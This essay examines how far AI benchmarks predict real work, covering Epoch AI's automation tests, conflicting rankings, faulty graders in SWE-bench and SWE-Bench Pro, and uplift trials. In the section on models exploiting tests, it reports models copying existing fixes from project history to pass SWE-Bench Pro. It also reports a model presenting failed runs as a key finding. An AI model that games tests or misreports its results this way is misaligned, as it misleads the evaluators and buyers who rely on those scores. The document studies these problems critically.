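Epoch AI tested models on its own work. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, tried to hand his tasks over to AI agents, which failed all of them. Epoch AI then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*), six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

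The grading uses a rubric, a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Meeting all of them would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that involve judgment or picking up a style from examples. Models with openly available weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

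In November the group ran a follow-up with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on the group's general index.

Eleven tasks from one small research organisation are a narrow sample, and other employers may have easier work or lower standards. But the people who set this test know exactly what the work is for and what they would accept from a colleague, knowledge that the tests with hundreds of tasks have to approximate.

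### Why a 65% score can be a failed task

Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Much of such a report may be fine, but its conclusion is wrong, and nobody should publish it. Models may also be meeting only the easier requirements. For example, they can suggest promising research directions but have trouble turning them into workable experiments.

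Usefulness can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. An employee needs four hours to do the task alone. With the model, she spends an hour checking its output, then does the task herself if anything is missing.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Outputs that meet all ten | Average time per task |
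|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 4.9 hours |
| 80% | 11% | 4.6 hours |
| 90% | 35% | 3.6 hours |
| 95% | 60% | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 90% | 1.4 hours |

An improvement from 65% to 80% makes almost no difference, since she would still be better off without the model. A further 15 points, to 95%, saves her two hours per task. At some point the firm may also decide it no longer needs to check every output, which would save most of the remaining time.

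Epoch AI's test originally included a basic chart-making task. Fable 5.1 can now make an acceptable chart in one attempt most of the time, so the group partly automated this step of its daily work and removed the task from the test. Removing it makes the average score understate progress a little. If the task had stayed in with a perfect score and all tasks counted equally, the leaders' average score would have been about 68% instead of 65%.

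The invented example assumes that a flawed output is worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If the employee could repair only the missing parts, and each of the ten requirements took the same time, a model that met 65% of them would already cut the task to 2.4 hours. The change is therefore more sudden when mistakes are harder to repair. A chart with too much text might take a few minutes to fix. For the flawed pilot experiment, somebody would have to notice the problem, do new runs and draw new conclusions.

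In practice, failures on different requirements also aren't independent. GPT-5.5 in Codex earned an average of 64.7% of the available credit on the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, almost the same as the leaders' average at Epoch AI. It got full marks on 38.1% of those tasks, so its failures must have been concentrated in the others. Two models with the same average can finish very different numbers of tasks, and the number finished matters more to a firm that wants to hand over whole tasks.

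### Rank

General benchmark scores are a good guide to which model does better paid work when the models are far apart, but they are less reliable among the leading models. Newer models tend to have higher general scores and also do better on tests of paid work. All three models in the July update of the Remote Labor Index beat every model it had covered before.

| Model | Remote Labor Index (July 2026) | Agents' Last Exam (June 2026) |
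|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 24.0% |

These three models rank differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 is last on freelance projects and first on Agents' Last Exam, while Fable 5 beats Opus 4.8 on both. A buyer who chose the leader of Agents' Last Exam for freelance design work would have picked the weakest of the three for that work.

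Some of this could be luck. If the results of different models are independent, Fable 5's lead of 9.6 points over GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.5's lead of two points on Agents' Last Exam is less than half its standard error, so the two models might be tied there, or Fable 5 might be slightly better. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also swap places, but their gap on the Remote Labor Index is smaller than its standard error. These figures therefore don't prove that any pair of models truly changes order between the two benchmarks. They are better evidence that the size of Fable 5's advantage over GPT-5.5 depends on the work, because that advantage is 11.6 points larger on the Remote Labor Index than on Agents' Last Exam, and this difference is about twice its standard error.

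The harness doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, since both tests ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. But the Remote Labor Index added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision, and it gave Fable 5 a larger budget. The content of the tests is probably a bigger factor. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of multimedia projects, while the other test covers 55 fields and uses programs for most of its grading.

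An overall ranking can also differ from the ranking in the field a buyer cares about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Fable 5.1 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index that combines many benchmarks. On a version of the index that uses only software-engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on their own test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. They argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP or from a government list, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do, because AI's impact is spread very unevenly across the economy. Their approach is reasonable for tracking frontier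 models where they matter most, but GDPx deliberately leaves out real estate, which makes it less useful to a property manager.

### Level

General scores are much worse at predicting how often a model will succeed. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks. Sun and colleagues selected 105 of their own tasks that an agent can also attempt from the command line, and the same model and harness passed 23.3% of them.

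A model's score on one job-based test can't predict how high it will score on another either. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks at its highest reasoning setting, but on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both figures include ties as well as wins against a human's work, so the scoring rule is not the main reason for the gap.

The difference in scores between the two tests seems to depend more on the kind of work, and how tidily each test presents it, than on the length of the projects. Projects average 29 hours in the Remote Labor Index and seven in GDPval, but within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer for humans. If anything, they rose slightly. Current models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe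 music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Brand and Burnham describe another test, APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law take people only about two hours. Its top score in February was 30%, compared with GDPval's 74%. Its makers revised tasks to make them harder for AI models and added irrelevant files for the agent to sort through.

A buyer cannot convert a system's score on Agents' Last Exam into its score on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the first and 6.3% on the second, while Fable 5 scored 22.0% and 15.8%, so any conversion rule would be badly wrong about at least one of them. A conversion would have worked on ImageNet, where accuracy on the new photos was a nearly fixed function of accuracy on the old ones.

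The field of work also affects results more than the choice between leading models does. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar profiles across fields. Both earned roughly 55% to 85% of the credit in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, about half in business and law, and less than a quarter in education. A firm that knew only a model's overall score would greatly underestimate its performance in some of these fields and overestimate it in others.

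### Gain

A small gap between two models on a general index is a poor guide to the gap between them at work. Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 scores 38.2% and Astra 34.2%, according to the leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the test. The test has about 150 tasks, so the two models could be tied there too despite the four-point gap.

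In October, Fable 5.1 was three points below Astra on the index. The two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's own work. On MBABench 2.0, which has agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists Astra in Codex at 15.8% and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code at 7.9%, so a three-point lead on the index came with twice as many finished tasks. But Astra also scores 7.9% when it runs in ChatGPT instead of Codex, so the difference between two OpenAI products was as large as the difference between the two companies' models.

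Even a clear gain in benchmark score doesn't show how much the gain is worth. On the Remote Labor Index, each project had a spending limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose prices are higher. If every run had used its whole budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $600 with Opus 4.8 and $800 with GPT-5.5, compared with the freelancers' average charge of $600. The real costs were lower, because the limits were set so that few projects would reach them. But these estimates also leave out the time somebody would need to find the 38 acceptable results among Fable 5's 240. Even counting only the cost of model runs, a client could pay more per accepted project with Fable 5, the highest scorer, than with Opus 4.8, the runner-up.

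Agents' Last Exam shows a similar pattern. Running GPT-5.5 in Codex on all three groups of tasks cost about $570. Fable 5 in Claude Code cost about $2,400 and passed slightly fewer tasks. A ranking by pass rate leaves out this difference in cost.

### Rising fast from a low base

Defenders of general benchmarks have a good reply to all this. Scores on job-based tests are low, but they are rising fast, and general scores had pointed in that direction. In February 2026 the top score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%. Somebody who concluded from it that AI agents would be useless for freelance projects for years was out of date by July. Somebody who looked at the steady rise in general scores and expected the freelance results to follow was right. On Agents' Last Exam the best pass rate went from 24.0% in June to the 38.2% of Opus 5.5. (The test now has a version with 122 tasks, so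 these two figures may not be strictly comparable. But 38.2% corresponds to 58 tasks out of 152 and to no whole number out of 122, which suggests that the set of tasks is the old one.)

Arithmetic supports this reply. If a model has to get ten things right to finish a task, steady improvement at each of them produces very few finished tasks at first and then many. A general index can therefore rise smoothly while a job-based score stays near zero and then rises quickly, so the low score is not evidence that the index measures nothing useful. Brand and Burnham likewise expect models that improve on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to become more useful in practice, though more as assistants on separate tasks than as replacements for whole jobs.

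It is harder to say how fast the scores are rising. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, but the best agent's failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 84.2% of projects. Some of the increase also came from stronger harnesses rather than from the models.

The reply also concedes that a general index can show that models are getting closer to doing a firm's work, but not when they will be good enough for a particular task, which is what the firm needs to know. Fable 5.1 was good enough to make Epoch AI's basic charts. But when the group asked for a graphic in its house style and supplied plenty of examples, the model crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read.

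## How far can automatic graders be trusted?

Epoch AI could judge the work in its own test because its staff knew what they wanted. Most benchmarks use a cheaper, automatic grader, such as an answer key or a program, and a score can only be as reliable as its grader. Coding is a good field for checking automatic graders because programs can test other programs, and the results can be compared with the judgment of open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to a project's code are good enough to keep.

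### How SWE-bench grades a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns past repairs to open-source software into tasks. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), each task starts from an issue (a public report of a bug or missing feature) and the pull request (a developer's proposed change to the code) that resolved it. The benchmark's makers kept only pull requests that maintainers had merged into the project and that changed its automatic tests. They then restored the code to its state before the merge.

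The model gets the old code and the text of the issue, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the original fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything. A patch succeeds only if it passes all the tests.

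One task involves pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Programmers can note in their code what kind of data a variable holds, such as text, but pyreverse left these notes out of its diagrams. The issue is a request to add them.

The best-known version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and removing those that were unclear or had bad tests. The tasks come from 12 Python projects, and nearly half are from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain report that an experienced engineer could do about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. These small, clearly described repairs should be easier to grade automatically than most professional work.

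### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

A grader can make two kinds of error. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are good, a the chance that the grader accepts a bad answer, and r the chance that it rejects a good one. The expected score is then

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a grader accepts 10% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones.

| Answers that are good | Expected score |
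|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 80% |

This grader makes a weak model look slightly better than it is and strong models look worse. It also understates gains, since a real improvement from 50% to 80% adds only 21 points to the score. A perfect model would score only 80%, so people might conclude that AI progress had stalled.

An automatic grader still ranks models correctly if its error rates are the same for every model, but it may not if they differ. Suppose one model gives 60% good answers and another gives 50%, and the grader accepts 80% of the good answers from each. The second model is better at making bad answers look right, so the grader accepts 30% of its bad answers but only 10% of the first model's. The worse model then scores 55% and the better one 52%.

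### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgment of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. They decided whether to merge each patch or ask for changes, and METR did not tell them who or what had written it. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that had passed the tests and counts patches that failed them as rejected.

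Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. If the tests rejected no good patches, they must have accepted more than a third of the bad ones.

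The size of the adjustment is debatable. Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency affects human and AI patches equally. But a maintainer may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so its standard error is about 7 points, which METR leaves out of its calculations. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. It would disappear only if the baseline were about 40%, which is very unlikely. The gap also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 to 43 points.

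The maintainers rejected some patches only because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which the tests are meant to detect. One reason these patches passed is that SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original developer changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere.

The study has implications for how models rank as well as how high they score. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

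| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 ranks second on the tests and ties for last with the maintainers. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. I would not put much weight on the exact order, because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and the estimates are rough. METR considers only the large overall difference between the two columns robust.

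METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. A patch that needs only a change of style may still save its user most of the work. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap between the automatic score and the acceptance rate could be different for current models. There is also little evidence that the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but with a standard error of 5.5. Without GPT-5, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

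### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI looked for the opposite error in SWE-bench Verified, where progress had slowed by early 2026. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

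In the pyreverse task, for example, the hidden tests load a function by the name the original developer gave it, `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. A model that made the notes appear in the diagrams exactly as requested, but gave its function a different name, would fail before the tests checked any diagrams. About 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that were too strict in this way.

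Another 18.8% had tests for things that weren't in the task description. In one, the original developer had fixed three separate bugs in a mathematical function with a single pull request. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the tasks outside the audit may have faults too. If those 82 tasks were all impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%. (In practice the limit is not firm, since a model that remembers the original fix from its training can pass even an unfair test.)

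Auditors don't agree on how many tasks are faulty. In 2025, Brand and Denain rejected 14 of 40 especially hard tasks and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. METR's maintainers reviewed some patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. METR did not choose those issues at random, and even in a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two findings can also both be right, because a test may be written so that it would reject some correct patches, while most of the patches that models submit are wrong for other reasons.

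### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after concluding that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

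An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

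OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, which do not all move scores in the same direction. The first two examples below are from SWE-bench Verified, and the last is from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require a function name that the task never mentions | Lowers them |
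| Underspecified prompt | The tests check three bugs and the task describes one | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Raises them |
| Misleading prompt | The task asks for one space and the tests expect two | Lowers them |

Models can pass some broken tasks. If the broken 30% of tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%, but the best score was 80.3%. Even a model that passed every sound task must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, and models may also have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. A score of 80.3% therefore can't be corrected by simply adding points for the broken tasks.

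OpenAI is not a neutral judge of a test that its own models take, and most of the faults it found make models look worse than they are. But others had reached similar conclusions. The online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the benchmark the day after OpenAI first recommended it. The same page describes an audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figures are about 23% to 25%, excluding the low-coverage tasks, which are too easy rather than unsolvable.

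Faults like these can also change which model comes first. Researchers at Stanford (2025) warn that flawed questions can favour weaker models over better ones, and that developers may then invest in the wrong models.

### Models that exploit the test

Some models scored points on SWE-Bench Pro without solving the tasks. Software projects keep a record of every change to their code, and a copy of a project may include changes made after the issue was reported. According to The Decoder, some models found the correct solution in this record and copied it. The tests passed because the copied patch was correct.

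Looking for an existing fix is sensible for an engineer, but a score earned by copying one doesn't show how the model would handle a new bug, which has no fix to copy. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all project history after the date of the issue and blocks network access, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains.

A model exploits a test when it earns points through a flaw in the test instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. It can do this wherever the grader checks something easier than the real goal. Tests outside coding are also at risk. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

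Exploits damage rankings more than ordinary grading errors do, because they help only the models that find them. In the earlier formula, *a* rises for those models and stays the same for the rest. Stronger models may also be better at finding flaws, so a test that worked well for one generation of models could fail with the next.

Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June because of the copying, and replaced it with a test called DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. After the switch, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73 and just behind Claude Fable 5 at 77. The switch changed the ranking a buyer would see for the same products, though this doesn't prove that the new ranking is right.

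### Hard questions with wrong answers

Answer keys have faults too, and the usual way of making a benchmark hard tends to concentrate them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, is an example. According to Epoch AI, its makers first tested the submitted questions on leading models and kept only those the models got wrong. Experts then reviewed the remaining questions in two rounds.

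Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes those and keeps the other 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the right answer will not match the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% to about 21% before the reviewers begin. The reviewers then have to catch most of these errors in questions that few people are qualified to answer. This may help explain why the physicists in Sous's study found so many faults in the exam's physics questions.

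The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined version called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis lists it as having 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and now uses it in its main index instead of the original. In October, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* reported a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A smaller test is less precise. For two models that score around 68%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points with 1,000 questions, compared with 1.3 points with 2,500. The lost precision matters little if the refinement removed many wrong answers, since these can shift scores by far more than two points. But scores on the two versions are not comparable, so a model's higher score on HLE-Diamond is not evidence of progress since the original exam.

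### AI models as graders

On HLE-Diamond, an AI model checks whether each answer matches the key. A simple program might reject "one half" when the key has "0.5". The AI grader only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, which is much easier than answering the question. If the key is wrong, though, the grader will still mark correct answers as incorrect.

Other tests rely more on AI graders. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would merge a patch, the standard METR found missing from SWE-bench's tests. Artificial Analysis says the grading combines tests with a rubric that an AI model applies. A patch that fails any essential check scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the rubric's items.

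Claude Opus 5.5 leads the new version of the test with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Some other models fell much further. SWE-2 fell from 50.0%, ahead of Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0, to 23.9%, behind all three. The new version has stricter criteria but also larger and more varied tasks, so the stricter grading may not be the reason for these changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, which gives it a commercial interest in how people test such products.

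AI graders can score work that no program can test. Faros AI, a software company, compares models on tasks from a customer's past engineering work, where the old tests usually no longer run. It writes a weighted checklist for each task, and an AI model uses the checklist to score each patch from 0 to 1 without knowing which system wrote it. Such a grader reads the code without running it, so it may accept a patch that looks right but doesn't work.

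Small grading errors can add up when an answer has to meet every item in a rubric. In GDP.pdf, a test of answering questions about long documents, an AI model grades each answer against a rubric, and the answer passes only if it meets every item. Suppose a rubric has ten items and the grader wrongly marks each one as unmet 2% of the time. A perfect answer would then fail about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

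FrontierCode, HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf use AI graders and together make up 30% of Artificial Analysis's main index, so the graders' accuracy matters a lot to the result. The ranking barely changed when the firm upgraded its grading models in August, which is evidence that different AI graders agree, though they could share mistakes.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers a comparison between AI agents and engineers, although at finding faults in tasks rather than grading answers. The engineers agreed with the kinds of fault that the agents had flagged in 74% of cases. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in only 4.1%. If AI graders have the same weakness when they judge answers, they will tend to be too lenient with incomplete work.

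### Checking the benchmarks

Careful checking takes a lot of time. Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each task in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2. At that rate, checking SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks would take about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. AI agents can now do part of this work, and OpenAI says they have made faults easier to find than they were even recently.

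In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which grade benchmarks made by others as well as its own database's older entries.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the older entries, is now labelled "Flawed". On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart announced verdicts on four more benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Another four lacked enough information for a verdict. The sample is small and Epoch AI did not pick it at random, so these results don't show how often benchmarks in general are flawed.

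A label also omits the size and direction of the error, which a buyer needs to interpret a score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, that second score could cover the 482 public tasks that OpenAI's engineers did not count as broken. If two models changed places on that subset, their original ranking would have depended on the excluded tasks.

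## Do people do better work with higher-scoring models?

Even a benchmark with a perfect grader usually tests the model alone. At work, a person decides what to ask, reads the answer and chooses what to do with it, and a better model directly improves only the answer.

Suppose a user gives the model all the facts it needs 70% of the time, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, and the user acts on half of the correct answers. The user gets the right result in about 33% of cases (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5). A model that is right 99% of the time would raise this to only 35%. If the user kept the old model but learned to act on 60% of its correct answers, the share would rise to 40%. On a benchmark, where the question contains all the facts and the model's answer is final, the two models would score 95% and 99%.

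Users also spend time checking and revising a model's output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, on average, and more often when the request needed more expertise. This figure excludes any checking they did outside the chat. A better model reduces this work only if its users can tell that its answers need less checking.

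### Why researchers assign AI at random

Uplift is the measured change in a person's speed or quality of work caused by access to an AI system. Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is a bad way to measure it, because energetic people with many projects may be the first to try a new tool and would have produced more anyway. If researchers assign the tool at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else.

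Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports both an observational comparison and a randomized experiment. Social scientists who had adopted coding agents on their own initiative produced more research than those who hadn't, and an AI grader rated their work higher. Anthropic also randomly selected 400 researchers from a group that had not yet adopted them and gave them two months of access to its own coding agent, Claude Code. Over six months, these researchers started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

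Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so more papers may follow. The offer also changed behaviour only modestly. For example, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measures the effect of being offered an agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of adopting one.

Estimates without random assignment depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

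### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for differences between these developers and other programmers. These developers knew their projects well, so they may have had less to gain from AI than newcomers would.

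In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results and explain why they don't trust them. The data cover more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom were in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
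| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from +19% to −18% is slightly more than twice its standard error, if we treat the two estimates as independent and compare them on a logarithmic scale. So the tools probably became more helpful to these developers. But both follow-up intervals include zero, and Becker and colleagues consider the data very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

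The main problem was that fewer developers were willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If developers keep even a few tasks out of a trial, researchers can miss most of the time AI saves. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven take nine and a half hours and three take two hours, so AI saves 27.5% of her time. If she keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of 5%.

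The tasks that developers did submit show some evidence of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. AI may have sped up the tasks they held back even more.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer might put up with slow, tedious work for $150 but not for $50, so the cut probably worsened the selection bias. Even developers who stayed did not always finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

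Time also became hard to measure because some developers now ran several agents at once. If a developer spends an hour moving between three agents on different tasks and records an hour for each task, the data will show three hours of work. This overcounting and the selection would both make AI look less helpful than it is, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound.

Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt figures this large, and its first trial had already shown that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

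Still, the survey asked about something that task times don't measure. People with AI may choose different tasks, which METR calls task substitution. Suppose an analyst writes reports that take 10 hours and are worth $1,000 each. A dashboard would take her 20 hours and be worth $500, so she never makes one. AI then cuts the dashboard to 2 hours but doesn't help with reports. She is no faster at her old tasks and ten times faster at the new one, and the value of an hour of her work rises from $100 to as much as $250. A trial limited to her old tasks would show no uplift.

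### Fixed tasks and two models

METR's next design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids most of these problems. Every participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

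Participants never had to work without AI, they couldn't hold back tasks, and time spent waiting for an agent didn't count. Most buyers also need this comparison, since they are usually choosing between two models rather than between a model and nothing. But it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and the speed-up might have been different if METR had picked a target lower or higher than the eight-hour result. The study is a pilot on a single task, and a script's running time is far easier to measure than the quality of most research.

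The benchmark gap between the two models can't be converted into a predicted speed-up. The closest comparison in the tests of paid work is between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6. Fable 5 passed 1.4 times as many tasks as Opus 4.8 on Agents' Last Exam and 1.9 times as many on the Remote Labor Index. These ratios count work that a model finished alone, while METR measured how long people took to reach a given result, so the ratios aren't equivalent to METR's 1.8, even though the numbers are similar. The pilot is consistent with the higher-scoring model also being more useful to a person. METR would need to repeat it with many pairs of models to learn how the benefit varies with the score gap.

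### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial run by Oxford researchers in which the models did very well alone but the people using them did not. Its lead author also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.

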